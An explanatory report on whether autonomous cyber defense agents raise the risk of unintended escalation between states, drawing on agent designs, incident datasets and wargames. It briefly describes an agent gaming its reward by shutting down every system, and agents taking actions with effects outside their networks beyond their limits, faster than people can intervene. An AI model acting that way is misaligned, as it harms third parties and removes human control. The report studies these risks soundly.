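# Would Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents Raise the Risk of Inadvertent Escalation Between States?

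## What autonomous cyber defense and inadvertent escalation mean

Autonomous cyber defense is the protection of computer networks by software, called an autonomous cyber defense agent, that detects an intrusion, chooses a response and carries it out without a person approving that response. People still design the agent, set its limits and may monitor it. Inadvertent escalation, a term from the study of war, occurs when one state deliberately takes a step that it does not expect its rival to regard as crossing a line, but the rival does, and the conflict grows. The two subjects are connected because states constantly break into one another's networks, and militaries have begun to hand part of the defense to machines.

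The main arguments for autonomous cyber defense concern shortages of time and staff. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, an overview of work that began in a NATO research group, Kott (2023) argues that there are too few human experts for the number of systems that need defending. Hostile software may also cut or fake the link between a vehicle, for example, and the center that monitors it, and some attacks leave seconds or less to react.

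How far militaries have got is less clear. In a joint 2023 report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute knew of no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use, but that finding is now dated. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) describes agents that have moved beyond the laboratory and now plan and execute complex tasks in both defense and offense. The US national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, includes a promise to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption." *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives a more cautious account, in which fixed rules and human oversight still tightly constrain most systems in power grids and similar infrastructure, and fully autonomous ones are at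 an early stage.

### How a defense agent works

An agent begins with sensor data. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018), the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, lists the main sources: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load, traces of operating system activity, and information about the mission the system serves.

The software then looks for attacks by comparing the data with signatures of known attacks, or by checking for departures from a model of normal behavior, which is called anomaly detection. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, which signatures miss, but it often mistakes harmless traffic for hostile traffic. Human analysts have therefore had to review its alerts, but an autonomous agent acts without that review.

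The agent in Kott's design chooses a response by drafting one or more plans and checking them against its goals and constraints. It removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds precautionary ones. If there is no time for this, it falls back on simple rules that tie a condition to an action. The workshop report outlines a longer sequence, in which the agent moves to the next step only if the previous one produced no acceptable decision. The agent first looks for a match with stored patterns, then applies machine learning to the case, then asks a human operator, then searches through likely moves and countermoves, and finally enters a preset fail-safe state. It skips the operator when the communication link is down or time is too short, conditions that an attack tends to create.

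To carry out its plan, the agent may stop a process, cut a connection, quarantine files or shut down a whole machine. It monitors the effects and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong. It then restores the system to its last known good state and stores the outcome to improve later choices.

### Playbooks, trained agents and language models

In defensive software, a scripted playbook is a fixed if-then rule, such as "if this malware appears on a laptop, disconnect the laptop." Yazdinejad and colleagues do not count playbooks as agents, however fast they run, because a person chose the response in advance. An agent uses the context to select among several permitted responses.

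Engineers can build that capacity by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated network, a reward function scores each result, and the training program adjusts the agent toward actions that scored higher. The simulations have been small. In CAGE 2, a public competition that CSET examined, the network had 13 computers and the defender had 158 possible actions, of which the winning agent used 36. A real network offers vastly more possible actions, and an agent trained in one environment may do badly in another. The reward function can also encourage the wrong behavior. An agent rewarded only for keeping malware off all systems can succeed by turning them all off. Similarly, a reward that measures only the health of the defended network doesn't discourage the agent from damaging other networks.

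Agents built on language models start with general knowledge learned from text. They can read alerts and device settings, reason about them in words and write commands. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) divided this work among several agents running the same model. One proposed a defense, another turned it into commands for real firewall, switch and router software, and another criticized the commands. The researchers then replayed the original attack. Of the defenses the team of agents produced, 46.7 percent both hindered the attack and kept ordinary connections working, compared with 10.7 percent for a single agent with the same model and tools. The model, GPT-5.4 mini, was small, so stronger models may well do better. However, the tests ran in an emulator against scripted attackers, and the researchers checked connections with only one test message inside the network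 and one web request to the internet, which could not have detected harm to an outsider.

### Where the effects of a response fall

A response action is anything an agent does about an intrusion. Whose systems it affects matters most for relations between states. An outside effect is an effect on systems that the defender neither owns nor is authorized to run.

Suppose hackers working for a rival state steal a supply clerk's password and enter a military logistics network. They copy shipping schedules to a storage account they rent from a commercial cloud company. They work from a server in the rival's military network and send their commands through a router they have hijacked in a dental clinic in a neutral country.

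The agent can lock the clerk's account, isolate the affected computers and restore them from backup. If the effects stay inside the defended network, the rival loses its access and nobody else notices. But the effects can also spread, as in Yazdinejad and colleagues' example of an agent that isolates an electrical substation and unintentionally disrupts neighboring systems. The classification therefore depends on where the effects occur, regardless of where the agent sent its command.

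A response can also affect shared or commercial infrastructure. To stop the theft of the schedules, the agent might block all of the cloud company's addresses or reroute traffic around the company. Its other customers, perhaps in other countries, would then lose contact with the logistics network, and a supplier's orders might not arrive.

The agent could also go further up the hackers' path, enter the clinic's router, and delete the malware or disable the device. This would affect a hijacked machine belonging to a third party that has attacked nobody. *JP 3-12*, the US military's joint doctrine for cyberspace operations, calls cyberspace "blue" if the United States and its partners protect it, "red" if an adversary owns or controls it, and "gray" otherwise. An adversary controls a machine in this sense only if it can direct the machine to the exclusion of others, so a hidden presence is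 not enough. The clinic still runs its router, so the router would normally be gray even while the hackers are using it.

Finally, the agent could disable the server the hackers work from. This would take place on the adversary's own systems, in red cyberspace, and would directly affect its military.

Published designs mostly confine agents to the network they defend. CSET envisions no action beyond it, and Kott would let an agent copy itself only from one friendly computer to another, under conditions set in advance. Kott worries most about damage to friendly machines. These limits reflect what designers intend, though, and a military can give the same techniques a wider mission.

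### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, a thousand extra intrusions are not an escalation if both sides regard them as routine. Participants may disagree about which thresholds are significant. In 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense target in Bosnia for purely operational reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation.

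Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. The evening before its troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, for example, Russia launched a wave of cyberattacks with HermeticWiper, malware that makes computers unusable by deleting software they need to start up.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state takes a deliberate step without expecting the other side to see it as crossing a threshold. Herbert Lin gives an example in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) with two imaginary nations, Red and Blue. Red plants software in Blue's critical networks to collect intelligence, designed so that Red can add new functions later. Blue finds the software during a crisis. Although Red considers it spying, Blue sees that it could become a weapon at a moment's notice and may conclude that the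 attack has already begun. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the same ambiguity between the United States and China, where groundwork for a future attack is hard to tell from espionage, and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis cannot be dismissed.

Accidental escalation follows from an event that no leader ordered, such as a malfunction, a strike on the wrong target or a unit exceeding its orders. Kott and colleagues use Stuxnet as their cyber example of unintended reach. Its makers designed the worm for one specific target system, but it spread beyond that target. This accidental spread would have been escalation only if a state whose computers the worm reached had regarded it as crossing a threshold.

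Agents could cause both kinds of unintended escalation, inadvertent and accidental, and this report's question covers both. If a commander authorizes an agent to clean hijacked routers abroad and expects no one to object, a hostile reaction is inadvertent escalation. If the agent mistakes one address for another and disables a hospital's server, the escalation is accidental. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and rules of engagement, training and command discipline against accidents. Real episodes can mix these kinds, as when a false report of an attack leads a leader to retaliate deliberately.

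Escalation within cyberspace is also distinct from escalation from cyberspace to armed force. Lin treats how a cyber conflict intensifies and how it becomes a physical one as separate problems. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) calls the move from cyber conflict to armed conflict "Spark" and lists it alongside other mechanisms. In one, the threat of war leads states to hack more aggressively. In another, which is stabilizing, states find cyber operations less threatening because they are temporary and covert and cause no casualties. A long exchange of intrusions is thus weak evidence that war is near. An essay published by War on the Rocks stresses that modern forces depend on computers to find and hit targets, which could link cyber conflict to war. However, MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that few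 wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization.

### The argument in five premises

The fear that defense agents could draw two states into a conflict neither chose can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Agents will take actions that have outside effects.
2. Some of those actions will rest on mistaken facts or exceed the agents' limits.
3. The affected state will notice them and read them as hostile.
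4. It will answer more strongly instead of absorbing them.
5. The exchange will outrun human intervention.

The premises form a chain. Let N be the number of response actions in a year, and p₁ to p₅ the share that passes each step after passing the earlier ones. The expected number of runaway exchanges is then N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If half the actions pass each step, one in 32 passes all five; if a tenth do, one in 100,000 does. The total rises with the number of actions, but a single step that almost none of them pass can keep it low. The formula covers only exchanges that begin with an error. An accurate and authorized action abroad can also provoke a rival, and in that case premise 2 is not needed.

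Doctrine, orders and the way networks connect are relevant to premise 1. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that US defensive cyber operations take place both inside and outside the Defense Department's own network. US Cyber Command also practices persistent engagement, which means continuously contesting adversaries, including in networks abroad. It is still unclear how much of this work commanders will give to agents.

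The evidence for premise 2 comes from the recorded behavior of AI agents and from the practice of attribution, which means establishing which machine, operator and responsible state are behind an operation. An agent may identify the right machine but the wrong state, particularly if someone has planted evidence to make the operation look like another's (a false flag). Lin lists the need for a rapid response among the factors that make mistaken attribution more likely, because it cuts the investigation short.

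Premise 3 depends on perception, so the relevant evidence is how governments have interpreted defensive operations on foreign systems. Lin expects problems here because a state that harms its attacker in the name of defense may look like an attacker itself.

Premise 4 has the largest body of evidence. Researchers have counted cyber incidents between pairs of states with a history of hostility, and have run experiments and wargames. Much of the debate concerns restraint, the observed tendency of states to keep their cyber operations and responses well below what they could do. One explanation, cyber persistence theory, is that states are in constant contact in cyberspace and gain security and tacit limits through continuous operations rather than threats of retaliation. Serious escalation has been rare, but an article in Just Security attributes this partly to human operators who calibrated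 each operation, so the record may not apply to autonomous agents. States could still have a motive for restraint when agents replace those operators. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that autonomous agents will intensify competition between states, but still expects states to want to avoid undue escalation.

Premise 5 concerns the strength and timing of responses. Feedback gain is the strength of a response divided by the strength of the act that provoked it, so if the gain stays above one, each response is stronger than the last. Feedback lag is the time between an act and the response to it. Whether people can interrupt such an exchange depends on the lag and on their role in the process. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop or reverse what it does. Yazdinejad and colleagues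 contrast automatic responses in milliseconds with human procedures that take minutes to hours. That comparison covers only the defender, and the exchange would become too fast for people to interrupt only if the other state also responded quickly.

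## What the record of state cyber operations shows

For more than a decade, researchers have counted the known cases in which one state hacked another and checked what the victim did next. Their counts bear mainly on premise 4, that an affected state will respond more strongly instead of absorbing the act. None of these cases escalated out of control, but the victim's response exceeded the original operation more often than the usual summaries suggest.

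### How the main dataset works

Much of the debate relies on the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which the political scientists Ryan Maness and Brandon Valeriano began and now maintain with several colleagues. They look only at rival dyads, pairs of states with a history of hostility, and include an operation if published evidence ties it to one state in the pair and it targeted the other. They leave out criminals and independent groups. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the team explains that each entry in version 2.0 comes with a news article and a technical report. US operations are also included only if they have been publicly attributed, so the dataset omits any that Washington has kept secret.

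An entry usually covers a whole campaign. One entry can contain thousands or even millions of separate intrusions, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. The researchers score each entry's severity from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means probing a network, scores of 7 and above imply sustained damage on a national scale, and 10 means mass death as a direct result.

The researchers coded each response as the most severe cyber operation by the target state within one year. Sanctions, indictments and air strikes do not count, so a state that answered a hack by expelling the attacker's diplomats would appear to have done nothing. A year is also a long window for rivals that often carry out cyber operations against each other, and an operation already in preparation may be recorded as a response to an unrelated one.

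### How often states responded, and how strongly

*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014), which used the dataset's first version, found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries. Version 1.5, which the Cato paper analyzes, covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage and 89 were disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails. The other 35 were degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's network.

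About two-thirds of the operations, 184 of 272, drew no cyber response within a year. States responded more often to degradation (49 percent) than to disruption (34 percent) or espionage (28 percent).

The Cato paper concludes that responses rarely bring an increase in severity. Sorting the scores in its appendix by whether the response was weaker or stronger than the original operation gives a more mixed picture:

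| Severity of the operation | Operations | No cyber response | Weaker response | Equal response | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 272 | 184 | 19 | 39 | 30 |

Stronger responses followed 30 operations, which is 11 percent of all operations and 34 percent of the 88 that drew any response. If the severity score is a measure of strength, the feedback gain from premise 5 was above one in about a third of the recorded exchanges.

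Twenty of the 30 increases followed operations that scored 1 or 2, where a state has little room to respond more weakly. Four operations that scored 2 were each followed by a response that scored 5, although the one-year window makes it hard to know whether the two were connected. Only one of the 67 serious operations, those that scored 4 or more, drew a stronger response, and no response scored above 6. A higher score is not necessarily escalation, since rivals who trade website attacks every month may see no threshold between a 2 and a 3.

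Of the 35 responses that scored 4 or more, the Cato paper links 25 to US "active defense" against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. US operators waited on the adversary's networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at specific threats. The strongest responses were therefore mostly counterattacks on intruders, a task that a military might one day delegate to an agent. These counterattacks did not lead to war, but people selected the targets and had time to study them.

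Damage is also an imperfect guide to how a state will react. In an early test, Maness and Valeriano scored how hostile or cooperative rivals were toward each other in each week from 2001 to 2011 and compared the scores with the dates of cyber incidents. Most types of incident had no statistically significant effect. Floods of traffic made relations worse even though they do little lasting harm, while potentially more dangerous infiltrations did not. Operations meant to change the target's behavior also worsened relations. Maness and Valeriano suggest that traffic floods provoke fear out of proportion to their effects. If so, an agent that visibly takes a foreign service offline for an hour could cause more anger than one that quietly deletes malware from it.

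### What newer data add

Version 2.0 extends the dataset to 2020 and contains 433 incidents, of which 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent disruption and 10.7 percent degradation. No incident scored above 6, but 115, or 27 percent, scored 4, compared with 19 percent in version 1.5. Some of that rise may come from better collection, since the team rebuilt the older data as well as adding new years. The totals also shift as the researchers revise their cases, and the Modern War Institute article lists 266 incidents for version 1.5 instead of 272. The article gives no new breakdown of responses, so the response rates above come from the period before 2017.

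Herrmann (2023), in *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, does not read the update as further evidence of restraint. She compares the years before and after 2011 and argues that restraint weakened as states found more uses for cyber operations, though she accepts that states hold back much of what they could do.

Other datasets are broader. Harnisch and Zettl-Schabath's *Security through obfuscation* presents a dataset of 1,265 incidents from 2000 to 2019, including crime and operations by non-state actors. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, or EuRepoC (2023), includes operations that breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and counts foiled attempts only in limited circumstances. In the last quarter of 2025, EuRepoC (2026) recorded 207 operations, 21 above its long-term quarterly average, with a mean intensity score of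 3.13, compared with 2.94 historically. These increases could reflect more hostile states or more thorough reporting, and the figures do not show whether any of the operations were responses to others.

How much escalation researchers find depends heavily on what they count. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) examined 54 cases and labeled 33 escalatory, 15 not escalatory and 6 ineligible. Its method picks up campaigns that intensify while staying below armed conflict, whereas much of the earlier literature looked for military crises or war. The two results are compatible because cyber campaigns may often grow more intense without bringing the states any closer to fighting.

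### The United States and its four main rivals

Case studies are a useful check on counts, which cannot show why a state responded as it did. In *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), a chapter of their book, Erica and Shawn Lonergan traced US interactions with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. They found almost no escalation, even though they concentrated on rivalries in which it seemed most likely.

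The US government responded to a decade of Chinese espionage first with diplomacy, then with indictments and economic measures. According to the Cato paper, Washington also retaliated covertly while it negotiated a 2015 agreement to limit economic spying. For Russia, the Lonergans examined election interference and operations against critical infrastructure. They found little support in either rivalry for the idea that espionage campaigns frighten states into a spiral of countermeasures.

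The United States was far stronger than North Korea or Iran and might have felt free to hit them harder. It was more willing to use cyber operations against them. For example, US operators targeted the command and guidance systems of North Korean missiles before or during test launches, according to the Cato paper. The operations failed to stop the program, and North Korea did not escalate in return. The Lonergans conclude that nothing the United States did in these two rivalries could reasonably be called escalatory.

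That conclusion involves judgment, and a researcher using Arfaoui and colleagues' broader definition might code some of the same episodes differently. All four rivalries also include the United States, so the cases are better evidence of how one careful and powerful state behaves than of how states behave in general. A weaker government with less intelligence about its attacker might react differently.

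### The hardest cases

**The US-Iran crisis of June 2019.** In May and June, explosions damaged oil tankers near the Persian Gulf, and the United States blamed Iran. On June 20 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. US Cyber Command instead attacked computer systems that Iran used to track ships and, according to press reports, to control missiles. No comparable Iranian cyberattack became public, and the crisis eased until December, when a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States then killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops.

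Some scholars see the June operation as an "off-ramp," a way to respond without bloodshed. The sequence fits both that reading and a simpler one, that neither government wanted a war that summer and the cyber operation made little difference. Fischerkeller argues in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* that research gives no basis for confidence that such operations calm a crisis, and that an intended off-ramp could make it worse.

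**Israel and Hamas, May 2019.** During several days of rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli air strikes, Israel's military announced that it had stopped an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and had then bombed the building where the group's hackers worked. Healey and Jervis (2020) call this the main publicly known case of a physical attack in response to hacking. They note that Hamas is not a state and maintain that no state had ever answered another's cyberattack with conventional violence. The hacking also did not start the exchange of fire, which was already under way. The case still shows a gap in the data, because a dataset restricted to states leaves it out and one that excludes most failed attempts might too.

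**Albania and Iran, 2022.** In July 2022 a destructive cyberattack hit Albanian government systems. Albania was sheltering the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and according to the Modern War Institute article, a conference connected with the group prompted the attack. Albania considered invoking Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause, but instead cut diplomatic relations in September and expelled Iran's diplomats. Iranian hackers then struck again, and US agencies judged that they were probably retaliating because Albania had publicly blamed Iran and cut relations.

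Of these cases, Albania's comes closest to what premise 4 describes. A cyberattack led Albania to break diplomatic relations with Iran, and that non-cyber response provoked a second cyberattack. The coding rule of version 1.5, however, would not count the break as a response. The exchange took about two months, which gave both governments ample time to decide on each step, and it stopped well short of armed force.

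Russia had decided to invade Ukraine before it launched the cyberattacks that accompanied the 2022 invasion, so the attacks did not cause the war. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan, 2022) argues that their negligible role reinforced the record of cyber operations not leading to escalation. *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (Perkovich, 2022) was more cautious. It described the war as the first in which both sides had advanced cyber capabilities and used them, and said firm conclusions had to wait until the war was over.

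Later studies mostly support the view that the cyberattacks were numerous but limited. Clipea (2026), in *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics*, cites a review by Aviv and Ferri in which traffic floods made up 75 to 85 percent of the cyberattacks on Ukraine and highly destructive "wiper" malware made up 2 to 3 percent. Where hacking had little effect on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Russia turned to physical strikes on data centers and telecommunications equipment. Clipea also cites a count by Duguin and Pavlova of 1,998 cyberattacks and operations by May 2023, affecting Ukraine, Russia and 49 other countries. Effects outside Ukraine and Russia were thus common, and none of the other countries entered the war because of them. But these attacks took place during an existing war, so we can't tell from them whether a cyberattack would start one.

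**Venezuela and Iran, 2026.** The same limit applies to two recent US operations. In January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft, and Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the city's lights. Leaders had chosen to use force, and the cyber operations supported that choice. Venezuela had little ability to retaliate, in cyberspace or elsewhere.

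EuRepoC (2026) recorded 45 cyber operations against the United States in the first quarter, with no measurable departure from the long-term average, even though the United States and its partners went to war with Iran on February 28. The war covered only the last month of that quarter, though, and victims often discover intrusions late. The count also treats trivial and grave operations alike. The figure is modest evidence that even open war need not cause an immediate surge in cyberattacks, and it comes from a conflict in which Iran could retaliate with missiles instead.

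### How much the absence of escalation can rule out

If Healey and Jervis's claim is correct, no operation in the dataset led the target state to use armed force against its attacker. This does not prove that the risk is zero, but it does limit how high the risk is likely to be. Suppose each operation has the same probability p of leading to armed force, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no such outcome in N operations is then (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. This bound is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

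The result depends on which operations one regards as relevant:

| Cases without armed escalation | N | Upper bound, 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents, version 2.0 | 433 | 0.7% |
| All operations, version 1.5 | 272 | 1.1% |
| Operations scoring 4 or more, version 1.5 | 67 | 4.5% |
| Degradation operations, version 1.5 | 35 | 8.6% |
| Operations scoring 5 or more, version 1.5 | 15 | 20% |

The upper bound of about 1 percent for hacking in general is fairly reassuring, but the bound for serious attacks is much higher. Even the lowest bound, 0.7 percent, would offer little reassurance if agents acted often, because 10,000 actions a year with outside effects would be compatible with 70 armed escalations. The true rate is probably far lower, but to rule out a rate above one in 100,000 by this method, researchers would need 300,000 cases without an escalation.

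The operations are not independent either. They cluster in a small number of rivalries, and the same leaders and policies shape many decisions within each. If either all or none of the operations in a rivalry would lead to escalation, the sample is closer to the 20 rivalries of the 2014 study than to 272 separate trials. The ceiling on the chance that a given rivalry escalates over the period is then about 15 percent.

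Secrecy biases the record in more than one direction. Valeriano and Maness (2018) acknowledge in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that researchers can hardly observe failed attempts or undiscovered intrusions, and that no such dataset is complete or free of bias. Many of the missing operations presumably caused no crisis, since a crisis would have drawn attention to them, so including them would lower the estimated rate of armed escalation. Secret responses are missing too, so the share of operations that drew a response is probably too low. The count of zero armed escalations is more reliable, because a state can hide a hack much more easily than an air strike, although it can hide the reason for the strike.

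The period the record covers is a larger problem. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* attributes the calm record to the relative peace among major powers since 1991 and warns that the same capabilities may become destabilizing in an acute crisis. In 2021, Fischerkeller knew of no experience with cyber operations in a militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, where the stakes are high, war is a real prospect and there is pressure to act quickly. N is therefore zero for such crises, and the rule of three gives no ceiling. He also expects accidents to be harder to explain away in a crisis, because a government that already fears an attack may be suspicious of an error it would ordinarily treat as a mistake.

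Even a very large N would not settle the question for autonomous agents, because the rule holds only if the next case comes from the same process as the previous ones. People chose almost every operation and response in the recorded cases. They could drop a plan that looked too provocative, so the dataset contains mainly operations that somebody had judged safe enough to attempt. An agent would act on different information and make different mistakes. It might also take many small actions, such as blocking addresses or disabling hijacked machines, that researchers would never record as operations with an impact on foreign policy. The dataset's key variables, including target, method, severity and objective, do not separate intended effects from unintended ones, so researchers cannot use it to calculate a human error rate to compare with an agent's.

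The record is a better guide to how the receiving state would behave. If an agent disables a foreign server and officials in that country still decide how to respond, their past behavior is relevant. They have usually absorbed such acts or answered them in kind, even when the damage was considerable. That is a reason to doubt premise 4 in peacetime, if officials react to an agent's action much as they would to a human operator's. If the receiving state also leaves its response to software, the record contains almost nothing comparable.

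## How people respond to cyberattacks in experiments and wargames

The historical record cannot show how a government would have reacted if a missile had caused the same damage as a hack. Researchers can study this in experiments by giving people the same story with one detail changed and comparing their answers. They can also stage crises that have never happened, including the one Fischerkeller found missing from the record, in which two nuclear-armed peers use cyber operations on the brink of war. Most participants in these studies preferred a limited response to a cyberattack, which counts against premise 4. But a sizable minority would have used force, and the studies stopped before the other side could respond.

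### Cyberattacks and physical attacks with the same effects

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and had each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. They explain on the political science website Good Authority that participants read about a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack, and that the severity of the consequences varied. When a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of participants were willing to retaliate with air strikes, compared with 55 percent when a conventional attack killed thousands and 62 percent when a nuclear attack did.

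People therefore do not judge an attack by its damage alone. Kreps and Schneider suggest that participants may have been less sure who was responsible or found it hard to imagine a cyberattack on that scale. Deaths from a failed power grid would also come days after the attack, without the immediate fear that bombs cause. These explanations are guesses. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin call the reason unclear in a later study, *Responding to Uncertainty*, because other researchers have found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism.

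Four in ten participants still supported bombing a country over a cyberattack, so the remaining support was also larger than the 13-point gap. The attack in the story, however, was far worse than anything in the datasets.

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary attack at once to estimate the effect of each. Americans supported retaliation in kind, but were willing to go further as economic damage and casualties rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against unaffiliated individuals. Deaths drew the most drastic responses, but according to The World's *ladder theory part ii* (2022), billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. So a defense agent could provoke strong public anger without hurting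 anyone, for example by shutting down a foreign payment system.

### Crisis simulations with and without cyber options

Brandon Valeriano, who co-founded the main incident dataset, and Benjamin Jensen studied how people manage a crisis rather than react to a single attack. They gave 400 participants briefing packets, modeled on the US National Security Council's, about a confrontation between two imaginary nuclear powers, Green and Purple. The participants included 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials.

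Jensen and Valeriano randomly assigned participants to four groups of 100. The groups differed in whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations in the crisis and whether participants could respond with cyber options. Participants gave an initial preference and then chose up to three specific responses, which the researchers had scored for escalation.

| Rival using cyber operations? | Cyber options on the menu? | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate | Unsure | Total score above average |
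|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 | 48 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 | 41 |

Only 20 of the 400 participants initially wanted to escalate. Participants who saw signs of a rival's cyber operations were no more likely to choose escalation (8 of 200) than those who did not see them (12 of 200). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

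Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber options moderate a crisis. Participants' initial preferences support this only when the rival was not using cyber operations. In that case, having cyber options raised the number who wanted to de-escalate from 28 to 57. When the rival was using cyber operations, the options made almost no difference, and this case is closer to the situation of a state that has just found a foreign agent in its network. Participants' specific responses support the conclusion better. Of those with cyber options, 30 percent put together a response with an above-average escalation score, compared with 45 percent of those without, and the difference appeared whether or not the rival was using cyber operations.

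Those scores reflect the researchers' view of how provocative each response is, and a rival may disagree. For example, in the group that had cyber options but saw no sign of rival cyber activity, the most common replacement for a military response was to compromise soldiers' personal data, through identity theft and other means. Participants chose this over a public show of force with ships and aircraft. It avoids the risk of a collision at sea, but a government might not consider it milder if its soldiers lost their savings.

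### The cyber-nuclear wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with much higher stakes. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

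The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a way to break into the network through which the neighbor's leaders controlled their nuclear weapons and probably block launches for a time. A vulnerability meant that the neighbor could do the same to the team.

Teams were cautious in the first crisis. They relied mainly on diplomacy and sanctions, although 40 percent included cyberattacks on military targets and 30 percent on civilian ones. No team used nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, 85 percent launched air attacks and 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons.

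No team that had only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons in the game, although many scholars had expected a vulnerable state to panic and strike first, before it lost control of its weapons. Many of the players on those teams (60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second) said the vulnerability had led to greater nuclear restraint. Confidence in an exploit was more dangerous. In the second crisis, 21 percent of the teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of the teams with both an exploit and the vulnerability. If the four groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent about six and three teams, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The contrast with the teams that had no exploit, none of which used nuclear weapons, is harder to attribute to chance.

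Players also trusted the exploit more than the evidence justified. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, hedged language. Yet 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it in the second crisis, as did 92 percent of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans. Many players called the exploit a less escalatory option because it was covert. But a government that suddenly loses contact with its nuclear forces might well think that a first strike is coming, so using the exploit could lead to inadvertent escalation.

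In the result closest to autonomous defense, many teams responded to their own vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or even to machines, so that they could still retaliate. One team planned to protect its network by bringing it "to an autonomous level." Another authorized local commanders to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked the control network, even without a nuclear attack. Schneider and colleagues describe individual plans but give no percentage, so it is unclear how common this was. The plans do suggest that fear of hacking can lead people to remove human control where a mistake would do the most harm.

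The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The figures for nuclear use therefore come from something near a worst case, and they are weak evidence of how a state would respond to losing an ordinary server.

### Deniable attacks

States often hide or deny their part in an operation, and a defense agent's outside effects might also be hard to trace to a government. Experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on whether deniability makes retaliation more likely.

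In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about attackers who had crossed into Somalia and struck US forces in a coastal city, causing casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attack was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock assume that states can more easily deny responsibility for cyberattacks and attacks by insurgents. The cadets chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

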